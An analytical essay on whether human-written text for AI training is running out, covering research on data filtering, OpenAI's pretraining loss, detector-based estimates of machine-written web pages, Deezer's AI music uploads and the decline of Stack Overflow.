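In its estimate, Epoch AI assumes that developers will discard 60–90% of web text because of its poor quality. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that with enough computing power, it may be best not to filter the data at all. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a 240-trillion-token copy of Common Crawl.

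On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept any document with at least two common English words, which was about half of the text, and the strictest kept 2.1%. The raw text gave the worst results with little computing power but the best with the most. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the raw text after enough training, but the 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better with it than with most of the filtered versions.

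Mohri and colleagues then added junk to the training data. Strings of made-up words did surprisingly little damage to large models. Documents with their words in random order helped a 330-million-parameter model in most cases, once it had trained for long enough. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn something from it. Their explanation is that a large model has room to handle bad text separately from good text, while in a small model the two interfere.

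Raw text overtakes filtered text only with enough computing power. With a billion-parameter model, it overtook RefinedWeb, a well-known filtering method that keeps 13% of the text, after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample. It took three passes with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. By extrapolation, training on all 240 trillion tokens would beat the filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the largest known training run. Below that scale, filtering is still worthwhile. If training compute continued to grow fivefold a year, a developer could reach 10³⁰ operations around 2030. Mohri and colleagues cite a slower forecast, of 10²⁹ operations by 2030.

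If developers eventually stop filtering, the supply of distinct text from the indexed web would rise from about 100 trillion tokens to the full 510 trillion. But the larger supply wouldn't be five times as useful, because the experiments show only that the discarded text does more good than harm. The experiments also used pages from before 2023, which contain little AI-generated text, and Mohri and colleagues consider it unclear whether newer crawls would work as well. False statements could also hurt, since a model trained on many pages that give Copenhagen as the capital of France will learn that error. But when Mohri and colleagues briefly checked pages related to exam questions, those supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

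Looser filtering could matter more for variety than for quantity. The English-language filter removed about 72% of the text, which would include any Breton. But Mohri and colleagues measured loss only on English web pages, educational texts and synthetic texts. These tests would not show whether a model had learned more about small languages or obscure places.

### Compute efficiency and data efficiency

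Developers often announce that they've made pretraining more efficient, but this makes the supply of human text last longer only if the gain is in data efficiency, which means getting the same result with fewer distinct tokens. Compute efficiency means getting the same result with fewer arithmetic operations. Improving data efficiency can reduce compute efficiency. Kim and colleagues' ensembles, for example, use a lot of extra computing power so that they need less text.

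Magic, a company that builds coding models, matched the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 50 times less computing power. Its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives 1.6 × 10²³ operations for one of its models, but not the number of parameters or tokens. By the formula C = 6ND, that is enough to train 36 billion parameters on 0.7 trillion tokens, or 3.6 billion parameters on 7 trillion. Both token counts are far below DeepSeek's 33 trillion, so Magic may also have saved a lot of text, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. Magic deliberately favoured coding and AI research over subjects such as local news and facts about notable people, so its gains may not extend to the tails.

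Better human text has made training much more compute-efficient. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Improvements in the datasets reduced the computing power needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for improvements in the models. In 2019 the standard open dataset had only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 developers could select pages from scrapes of the whole web, using classifiers that predict which ones will help a model most.

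This is some reason to worry about the supply, because "you can only curate a fixed set of data by so much", as Patel and Han put it. They have no particular evidence that progress is about to stall, and they didn't test synthetic data. Their runs were also tiny, using at most 10¹⁹ operations, while the largest known run used about 50 million times as many. They suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have room for both good and mediocre text. That fits Mohri and colleagues' results.

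It is uncertain how far these small experiments apply to frontier models. Magic found that many changes that improved tiny models didn't improve big ones, and it now tests each change on three models spanning a hundredfold range of computing power. The general trends probably carry over. Good text loses little of its value on a second pass in every experiment here, and the case for looser filtering gets stronger as models grow. The exact multipliers are much less reliable. Estimates of when repeated text loses half its value range from 4 passes to 25, and they all come from models far smaller than frontier models.

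Greater data efficiency could also help developers keep models up to date, since a model that learns more from each token needs less new writing for an update. However, greater efficiency can't help with events that nobody has written about.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The most direct evidence about frontier models comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published in November 2026. It gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured as log-perplexity, the −log P penalty averaged over all the tokens in a test text. OpenAI tested each model after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, so the results reflect what the model learned from predicting text.

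overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probability, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the later model gave it 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated how quickly pretraining loss fell across 13 models. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

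If a shortage of text had halted pretraining, the loss should have levelled off, and for a while it nearly did. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Sutskever made the "peak data" speech in the middle of that period. The loss has fallen since February 2026, but not because people suddenly started writing far more. Either OpenAI had enough text all along, or it found a way around the shortage, such as better use of the same text, private data or generated data.

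gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had simply failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a lot of unused computing power at once. gw presents this as the explanation to beat rather than as a certainty. If it's right, engineering problems caused the flat stretch, and the steep fall is partly a one-time catch-up that shouldn't be projected forward.

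The record is also limited as evidence about human culture because OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase. Developers can lower that loss by putting more code in the training mix. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) mentions choosing the amount of code as an example of the unglamorous work that may still bring gains. Raschka takes the chart as evidence that pretraining hasn't hit a plateau. That seems right for code, but a model could improve quickly at predicting code while learning little more about history or small languages such as Breton.

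The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to guess, so the later models would look worse than they are, which would account for some of the flat stretch. The test set is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

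In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published a curve showing that the company's loss has been falling over time, as OpenAI's has (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). These declines make it less likely that a shortage of text has stopped progress in pretraining across the industry.

Outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI has become more data-efficient. OpenAI's chart plots loss against time. Raschka would have liked to see loss plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the improvement came from bigger training runs. To measure data efficiency, outsiders would also need to know how many distinct tokens of human text each model trained on, which OpenAI doesn't disclose.

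## Measuring how much new material is still made by people

Getting more out of old text does little for freshness, which depends on what people are writing now. Since late 2022, language models have written a growing share of new text on the web, most of it unlabeled, so researchers estimate the human share by running detection software on large samples of pages. Their estimates of the machine-written share in 2025 and 2026 range from 10% to 50%, partly because the studies counted different things.

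### How detectors work and how to correct them

Some detectors learn from labelled examples. The company Pangram, for instance, trained a small open language model to distinguish human texts from texts that models had written or edited. Other detectors, such as Binoculars, need no labelled examples. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a language model, adjusts for how predictable such text is in general, and flags text that is unusually predictable. This method can wrongly flag famous texts. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes a system built on Binoculars that flagged a website hosting the Bible, which appears so often in training data that language models can predict it easily.

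A false positive is a human text that the detector flags, and a false negative is a machine text that it misses. The detection rate is the proportion of machine text that it catches. The flagged share of a sample is therefore a mixture of correct flags and mistakes:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

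true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages, wrongly flags 1% of human pages and catches 60% of machine pages. The true share of machine pages is then (10 − 1)/(60 − 1), or about 15%, so the raw figure of 10% is about a third too low.

False positives distort the count more when machine text is rare. In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of websites are mostly machine text. With a false-positive rate of 1%, about a sixth of the flagged sites would be human-written, even if the detector missed nothing. As machine text becomes common, missed text matters more, and the raw count is more likely to be too low.

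The false-positive rate is fairly easy to measure, because nearly every flag on a page from before ChatGPT is a mistake. The detection rate is harder to measure, because researchers have to test detectors on text they know a model wrote, which may not resemble what people publish. Detectors also do too well on texts similar to their training data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) excluded such texts, and the measured detection rate of Pangram's open model on fully generated English fell from about 90% to 73%. Using the higher figure would have made the paper's estimate of machine text about 20% too low.

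### The share of all pages

In the largest study so far, Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They sorted web domains into six tiers by PageRank, a measure of how many well-connected domains link to a given one, and took extra pages from the small upper tiers to compare them with the rest. They then used a statistical model to correct for detector errors, allowing error rates to vary by type of page, and to reweight the sample to match the whole crawl.

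One estimate is that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Machine text is much less common at the centre of the web. In the top tier, which has a few hundred domains such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained it, compared with 27.5% in the bottom tier. The two lowest tiers contain about 70% of pages and account for nearly 79% of the increase in machine text since December 2021. Their sites include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant. This increase could make training data less varied, since models might learn about obscure places and trades from small sites, though the marketing copy on a site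 like the dog-walking service's was probably never very informative.

The share varied even more by type of domain. It was 29.5% on .com pages but only about 6% on American government and university domains. It was 32.8% on pages entirely in English and 17.0% on pages with no English. The language comparison is less reliable because the detector caught only 36% of machine text in the non-English tests, which covered only some of the languages in the sample.

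The narrow interval around 24% makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Visokay and colleagues used Binoculars as a second detector for English, but they estimated that it did hardly better than chance on real web pages, so the result depends mostly on Pangram's open model. They adjusted that model so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts in a test collection as AI-generated. On pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages, apparently because some website templates triggered false positives. The study's correction for these errors works only if the detector makes similar mistakes on newer pages. The study also excludes anything behind a login and any page with less than 500 characters of main text, so it doesn't cover most social media posts.

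The Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, got a much lower figure. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, drew 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and ran the same open Pangram model on them. It flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026. This figure is not corrected for the model's errors.

Pew's 10% is hard to reconcile with Visokay and colleagues' 32.8% for English-only pages. The two samples come from the same archive, a month apart. With Pew's false-positive rate of about 1% and a detection rate of 73%, the formula raises Pew's figure only to about 13%. Short pages could explain some of the remaining gap. About 42% of the captures in Visokay and colleagues' archive had too little text for their study. If Pew's sample had the same proportion of short pages, and none of them contained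 machine text, leaving them out would raise the 13% to about 22%.

The rest of the difference may come from how the two teams used the detector. Pew Research Center set its flagging threshold to match Pangram's commercial product. That threshold gave fewer false positives on old pages than Visokay and colleagues' setting. A stricter threshold would also miss more of the lightly edited text, so Pew's true detection rate may be well below 73%. The teams also extracted the pages' text differently. Until someone runs both methods on the same pages, a reasonable range for English is an eighth to a third.

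He and Govindan avoided some of these problems by classifying whole sites. They used Binoculars to score 15 pages from each of 117,069 English-language sites, after removing boilerplate and pages with little prose, and combined the scores. A detector that is often wrong about single pages can be quite accurate about a site if the same person or model wrote most of it. On test sites, the system wrongly flagged 0.12% of human sites and missed about 2% of machine ones. By this measure, 20.9% of sites that Common Crawl archived in the first seven months of 2026 were mostly machine text, up from 2.0% in late 2022. He and Govindan consider this a lower bound because Binoculars often misses text from the newest models.

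### The share of new pages

A crawl mixes new pages with pages that have been online for years, so the machine-written share of all pages understates how much new material comes from machines. In Pew's July 2026 sample, the detector flagged 35% of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. But only 10–15% of pages in a typical snapshot have a publication date in their code, and these pages are not a random sample.

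Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, reached the same figure by a different method. They drew monthly samples from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025, and used the earliest saved copy of each page. They ran Pangram's commercial detector on the longest paragraph if it was in English and had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, about 35% of new sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew's figure is for a year later, so the two results agree less closely than they appear to.

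The marketing agency Graphite found the highest share of machine-written text, but it studied only articles. Its *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (October 2025) covered 43,000 English articles and reported that machine-written ones had overtaken human ones in November 2024. It relied on one detector, which wrongly flagged 4.2% of older articles as machine-written. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026) averaged the results of three detectors over 55,400 articles, and Graphite's estimates fell by an average of 3.3 percentage points. By the newer estimates, machine-written articles made up 35.9% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release, 49.6% in early 2025 and 49.9% in early 2026.

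All three detectors had average error rates below 2% in Graphite's tests, so the correction changes the latest figure by less than half a percentage point. However, the agency tested them on articles that models had written from a short summary, and didn't check how well they detect machine drafts that a person has reworked.

The share of articles written by machines has been level for five quarters. Graphite suspects that publishers lost interest because these articles do badly in search results. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 forecast by Europol, the EU's police agency, that machines would generate 90% of online content by 2026. The current share of articles is far below that.

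This is compatible with Visokay and colleagues' finding that growth has sped up. Suppose that 11% of all pages are machine-written, that a fifth of pages are replaced each year, and that half of the replacements are machine-written. After a year the overall share is 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 50, or about 19%. This rise of 8 points is close to what Visokay and colleagues measured, and it happens without any change in the machine-written share of new pages. If that share stays at half, the overall share will keep rising towards half, more slowly each year.

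| Study | What it counted | Period | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, generated or edited | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, uncorrected | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages since ChatGPT, uncorrected | July 2026 | 35% |
| He and Govindan | English sites that are mostly generated | January–July 2026 | At least 20.9% |
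| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, generated or assisted | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mostly generated | Early 2026 | 49.9% |

Articles probably score highest because companies publish them to attract visitors from search engines, and a model can write one for almost nothing. Web pages in general also include school timetables and lists of spare parts. The results depend on definitions too, since Visokay and colleagues count pages that a person wrote and a model edited, while He and Govindan try to exclude them.

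The studies are also less independent than they seem. Visokay and colleagues, Pew, and Dolezal and colleagues all relied mainly on Pangram's detectors, and Graphite included one of them in its average. A systematic error in Pangram's software would therefore affect most of these figures.

### Whether the new text is more alike or less accurate

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web had changed in the ways people fear, by comparing the amount of machine text each month with several measures of the whole sample. As machine text increased, pages became more similar in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more positive in tone. Machine-written pages were 33% more similar to one another than human-written ones were, though both scores were very low, at 0.070 for machine pages and 0.053 for human ones on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

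These correlations come from only 33 monthly samples. The machine share rose through most of the period, so anything else that changed steadily would also correlate with it. The direct comparison between machine and human pages is better evidence that machine text is less varied, which matters for later models that train on it.

They found no significant link with factual errors or with sameness of style, although 83% of the American adults they surveyed believed that individual writing styles were disappearing. Neither finding is very reassuring. Fifty people each checked the facts in five articles, with some overlap, so only about seven articles were checked for each month. A sample that small could easily miss a real decline in accuracy. The style test compared texts by the three-character sequences they shared, and writers with very different voices can share most of those.

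### Uploads and listening in music

Music has better figures on new material, because a streaming service can run an AI detector on everything it receives. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the French service Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

Fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone faked the plays to collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, genuine listening could be as low as 0.15–0.45% of all streams. This is partly because Deezer leaves such tracks out of its recommendations, so other services may see more listening. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services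 in October 2026 already had at least one fully generated track in their playlists. One track is a low bar, but the figure suggests that these songs reach ordinary listeners.

Uploads are therefore a poor guide to what people hear, and the number of articles published online may be a similarly poor guide to what people read. Graphite says machine-written articles largely don't appear in Google's results. He and Govindan found a smaller difference between what is published and what searches return. In Bing's results for 10,000 how-to searches in 2025, 13.6% of the sites were mostly machine-written, and about two thirds of the searches had at least one such site in the top 20 results.

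### Why a share is not an amount

People can be making more new material even as their share of it falls. Suppose people publish 100 articles a month and machines publish none. Later the total doubles to 200 and the human share falls to 65%, so people now publish 130 articles, 30% more than before. When people made everything at the start, their output holds steady if their share equals the old total divided by the new one. A 50% share therefore means no decline as long as the total has at least doubled.

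Deezer's figures show this happening. The first row of the table, for January 2025, comes from Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer*. The next three rows come from Deezer's own releases: *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), a November release (2025), and *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). Dividing the number of AI-generated tracks by their share of uploads gives total uploads, and subtracting the AI-generated tracks from that total leaves the other tracks.

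| Date | Fully generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| October 2026 | 90,000 | about 50% | 90,000 |

The share of other tracks fell from 90% to about half, but their number hardly changed, so there is no sign so far that generated tracks have replaced them. The dip in September 2025 may be due to rounding in the inputs.

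"Other" includes songs that musicians made with some help from AI and fully generated songs that the detector missed, so not everything in it is purely human work. Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) reported that Deezer's detector recognised only certain generators. If the detector now misses 10,000 more tracks a day than it did in early 2025, human uploads have fallen by about a tenth and the table doesn't show it.

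There is no equivalent table for text. None of the web studies measures how much people publish in total, and the size of a Common Crawl snapshot depends on how much the organisation chooses to collect. Finding out whether people are writing less requires counting their contributions directly.

The share still matters to a developer who downloads a crawl of a fixed size. The average snapshot has about 1.6 billion pages with enough text for Visokay and colleagues' study. If 24% of them contain AI-generated or AI-edited text, about 1.2 billion are purely human, roughly a quarter fewer than a crawl of the same size would have contained before 2022. A developer can make up some of the loss by collecting more pages or by filtering.

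### Work with two authors

All of these figures are based on classifying each work as human or machine-made, but as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out, many articles are now a mix of the two. Someone may use a chatbot to outline, draft or polish a text. A detector analyzes only the wording, so it can't establish who supplied the content.

AI-text detectors can both undercount and overcount the new material that people contribute. If a Brazilian nurse writes up what she has learned about treating bedsores and has a model turn her notes into fluent English, a detector may well flag the page, although everything worth learning from it came from her. A student's paraphrase of a chatbot's answer will probably pass as human writing, even though it adds nothing that the model didn't already have.

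Detectors also differ in how they classify text written partly by people and partly by AI. Visokay and colleagues tested two of them on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with a language model, which typically produced about 77% of the text. Pangram's open model flagged 94% of these as AI-generated, while Binoculars flagged only 34%. Pangram's detectors also flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which the model had written less than 25% of the text. The detectors Graphite used put few articles in a mixed category (1.9% for Pangram and 6.4% for GPTZero), but this may only show that they tend to classify mixed work as either human or AI.

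He and Govindan tested their system on 328 human-written sites after having models rewrite the text. It classified no more than three as machine-written in any trial. It should have flagged them all under the definition of authentic production that counts a substantial rewrite as machine text. Their 20.9% is therefore probably too low for judging the supply of human work, while Visokay and colleagues' 24% may be too high, because it includes pages that a person wrote and a model only lightly edited.

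The same problem arises with music. Deezer's upload figures count only fully generated tracks as AI-generated, so they don't separate a song with human vocals over a generated backing from one made entirely by people. In the survey Wendel reports, 45% of people thought it acceptable for their favourite artist to produce, mix or master tracks with AI, so songs made partly with AI may well become normal.

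### Whether people are starting to write like models

People who read a lot of machine text may also start to write like it. If so, even text written without AI would become less varied.

Pew's word counts are suggestive but not conclusive evidence of how much new text people still write. On pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. Words typical of model output, such as "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 12 to 26, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. But the early 2023 counts must come from very few pages, because hardly any could have been published since November 2022. From the second half of 2023 to early 2026, those words rose by only about 21% and the construction by 26%, although em dashes rose by a factor of 2.7, more than they did from early 2023.

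These counts also mix people's writing with machine text, and the machine text alone could account for the whole increase in em dashes. If 35% of the pages are machine-written and people still use 5.8 em dashes per 10,000 words, the machine-written pages would need about 21 per 10,000 to bring the average up to 11.2. That is about one every 470 words, which is not a high rate for a chatbot. To show that people's own language has changed, researchers would need recent writing or speech known to be made without a model's help.

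A real shift in how people write would also bias the measurements. Researchers estimate false-positive rates from pages written before ChatGPT, and these rates would be too low if people now write more like models. Suppose a detector flags 30% of pages and catches 73% of machine text. With a false-positive rate of 4.5%, the corrected share is about 37%, but if the rate has since doubled to 9%, the true share is about 33%. Visokay and colleagues allow for some change in error rates after 2021, but they had to assume its likely size. Running the detectors on recent handwritten exam essays would be a more direct check.

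## Testing whether people are producing and sharing less

Researchers test whether people are writing less by counting contributions over time, preferably comparing the counts with those from a similar community that AI affected less. They have done this most thoroughly for Stack Overflow, because anyone can query its database of posts going back to 2008.

The claim that AI is draining the commons could mean several things. People may be visiting open sites less, which would be visible in traffic logs. They may be contributing less, which would mean fewer posts, edits or uploads. Their contributions may be getting worse, which can be tested only with a measure of quality that stays consistent from year to year. Or they may be producing as much as before but in places that outsiders can't read, in which case the same people's total output would hold steady while their public posts fell. People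 often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another, but a website can lose a third of its readers and still publish as many articles, at least until its advertising money runs out.

### How far Stack Overflow has fallen

Stack Overflow received 207,204 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026, a fall of 99.3%. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports these figures from the site's public query tool.

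| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| 2026 (January–July) | 12,322 |

The decline has sped up each year. Questions fell by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. The count for July 2026 was 78% below July 2025 and 34% above June 2026, but one month's rise is too little to tell whether the fall has stopped. The true fall is probably steeper, because the tool doesn't count deleted questions, and moderators and authors have had longer to delete the older ones.

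Stack Overflow was shrinking well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The number of questions fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, or about 8% a year. At that rate, people would have asked a little over a million questions in 2025. Starting the trend in 2020 gives a steeper fall of about 15% a year, and roughly 820,000 questions in 2025. The real number was about an eighth of that. On these trends, the older decline accounts for between a quarter and two fifths of the questions lost since 2022. Two fifths is probably too high, because 2020 was an unusually busy pandemic year.

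The earlier decline on Stack Overflow also occurred on Software Engineering Stack Exchange, a smaller site in the same network. *Software Engineers' Questions and Answers on Stack Exchange* (2023) reports that the number of questions there fell steadily after 2011. The share without an accepted answer rose from 32% to 56% by 2020, while the number of such questions stayed almost constant, so the total must have fallen by about 43%.

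AI may not have caused all the losses that the old trend doesn't explain. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, points to a moderators' strike in 2023 and later changes in the site's rules on AI content, and concludes that AI alone can't account for the fall. The strike followed years of friction. According to Community Data Science Collective's *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, the company introduced policies on AI-generated text without consulting the people who ran the site day to day. Some of them stopped moderating, and some left for Codidact, a user-governed rival.

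PPC Land cites research in which 49% of a sample of 968 posts by new users had problems such as being closed, getting no response or receiving unexplained negative scores. Such problems may well have made people quick to leave once they had somewhere else to ask. But the site was known for being unfriendly long before ChatGPT, and people still asked 1.3 million questions there in 2022.

### The comparison with similar sites

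del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, separated ChatGPT's effect from the older decline by comparing Stack Overflow with four sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less. Two were the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because OpenAI doesn't officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were mathematics forums, because the free version of ChatGPT was poor at advanced mathematics at the time. They counted the questions and answers on each site every week from January 2022 to May 2023 and fitted the model

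log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × treated + error

The site effect accounts for some sites always being busier than others, and the week effect accounts for holidays and anything else that affects all five sites. "Treated" is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much further Stack Overflow fell than the rest. The estimate was −0.163, which means posts were 15% lower on average over the six months (e^−0.163 ≈ 0.85). The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023.

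This is the best evidence that ChatGPT itself reduced contributions. Activity on the five sites had followed similar trends before the release, and the moderators' strike began in June 2023, after the data end. Some people in Russia and China could reach ChatGPT through VPNs, which would make the estimate too low. The result is weaker for questions alone, which fell by an average of 10%, a marginally significant change, so much of the measured effect came from people writing fewer answers.

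Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in half a year. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues equate this drop to more than five years of the earlier decline, but they also report that weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year, so the drop equals nearly three years of decline.

They also checked the result against Stack Overflow's 2023 survey of developers. People who used ChatGPT were 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week than otherwise similar people who didn't, or 2.7% less likely in relative terms. That is far too small to explain a 25% fall. They attribute the gap to the survey mostly reaching people who were still active on the site and missing those who had drifted away. This is plausible, given that three quarters of respondents had contributed at least once, but it means the survey only weakly supports the result.

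del Rio-Chanona and colleagues decided not to extend the comparison past May 2023. By then Russian and Chinese users were getting capable models of their own and chatbots were improving at mathematics, so the comparison sites were no longer good stand-ins for a world without AI. The causal evidence therefore covers six months and a fall of about a quarter. Most of the decline came later, and for that there are only raw counts. A site with fewer people answering is also less worth asking, so part of the later fall may be the site's own shrinkage feeding on itself.

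### Whether only the easy questions left

Duplicates make up only about 3% of posts, so the loss can't be explained by people no longer repeating old questions, which would matter much less. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also looked at votes. If ChatGPT had displaced mainly bad questions, the share of questions with negative scores would have fallen, but it didn't change, and neither did the scores of answers.

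However, votes are a crude measure of quality, and most later work finds that the remaining questions are harder. Simon Business School's *Jinyang Zheng co-authors paper in Information Systems Research* describes a study in which questions became fewer but more complex and better on average. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports similar work by Neha Sharma, in which routine questions appear to have moved to AI tools while novel ones still needed people.

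*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. It used an AI model to grade 30 Stack Overflow questions a day over five years. The share of basic questions fell from an average of 33% before ChatGPT's release to about 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The code people pasted into their questions also became more complex, by a measure that doesn't depend on the AI grader.

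These figures are shares of a total that was falling sharply, so the next table applies them to the monthly counts. The result is only a rough guide, because Han and colleagues graded questions about the programming language Python, while the counts cover the whole site.

| Difficulty | Questions in an average month of 2022 | Questions in December 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 37,000 | 220 | 99% |
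| Intermediate | 59,000 | 1,160 | 98% |
| Advanced | 17,000 | 1,780 | 89% |

Easy questions on Stack Overflow declined fastest, so the share of advanced questions grew by a factor of 3.6. That growth would have offset a fall of up to 72% in the total number of questions, but the total fell by 97%. The average question is now more advanced, but the site receives about 90% fewer advanced questions than before.

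Han and colleagues found that common topics lost share to rare ones, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had earlier found larger drops for the most widely used programming languages, such as Python and JavaScript, which models know best. A more even spread of topics also doesn't necessarily mean more questions about rare ones. The rarest fifth of topics began with only about 8% of questions, and even if their share had doubled, the number of questions about them would have fallen by about 94%.

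Answers may have declined more than questions. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) compared counts before and after ChatGPT's release and found 14% fewer questions but 26% fewer questions with an accepted answer, down from 212,775 to 157,187. The study had no comparison site, and the newer questions may have had less time to attract an answer. If the difference is real, the site is also producing less evidence of what people value, since askers choose which answers to accept.

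The loss of Stack Overflow posts hardly matters in volume. At 60,000 posts a week and perhaps 300 tokens a post, the site was adding about 0.9 billion tokens a year in 2022, or roughly a ten-thousandth of a 10-trillion-token training set. Its value was in providing up-to-date information. When a new version of a library broke something, people described the error and others posted the fix, often within hours. Software companies still publish manuals describing how their programs should behave, but much of what programmers need to know is how those programs fail.

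### Who stopped contributing

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, compared Stack Overflow with developer communities on Reddit between October 2021 and March 2023. After ChatGPT's release, visits and questions fell on Stack Overflow, particularly on topics that ChatGPT handles well, but the Reddit communities showed no decline. Burtch and colleagues suggest that social ties protected the Reddit communities, since people go there partly to talk to other developers. The data stop four months after the release, so they don't show whether activity on Reddit has held up since.

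They also found that the losses on Stack Overflow came mainly from newer users. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they sorted posts by how often the author had posted before.

| Earlier posts by the author | Change relative to comparison sites |
|---|---|
| None | −8% |
| 1–10 | −22% |
| 11–100 | −22% |
| More than 100 | −15% |

The two teams used different comparison groups, and it isn't clear which result is right. The difference matters because a site that stops attracting newcomers will run short of experienced members a few years later, while a site that loses experienced members will have worse answers straight away.

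A more recent study by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months, according to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026). Less established users tended to leave first, but their rate of leaving didn't speed up as it did among users with high reputation scores, who steadily closed the gap. Ching's explanation is "signal compression", meaning that when anyone can produce an expert-looking answer with a chatbot, real experts get less credit for writing one and stop bothering.

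Records of when people left can't establish why they left. A simpler explanation is that experts on Stack Overflow, who mostly answer questions, had fewer questions to answer and fewer readers to impress. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues gave much the same explanation for their finding that experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions. Both explanations predict that experts will leave, but they imply different remedies. Labelling human answers might restore the credit that Ching has in mind, but it wouldn't bring back the people who used to ask questions.

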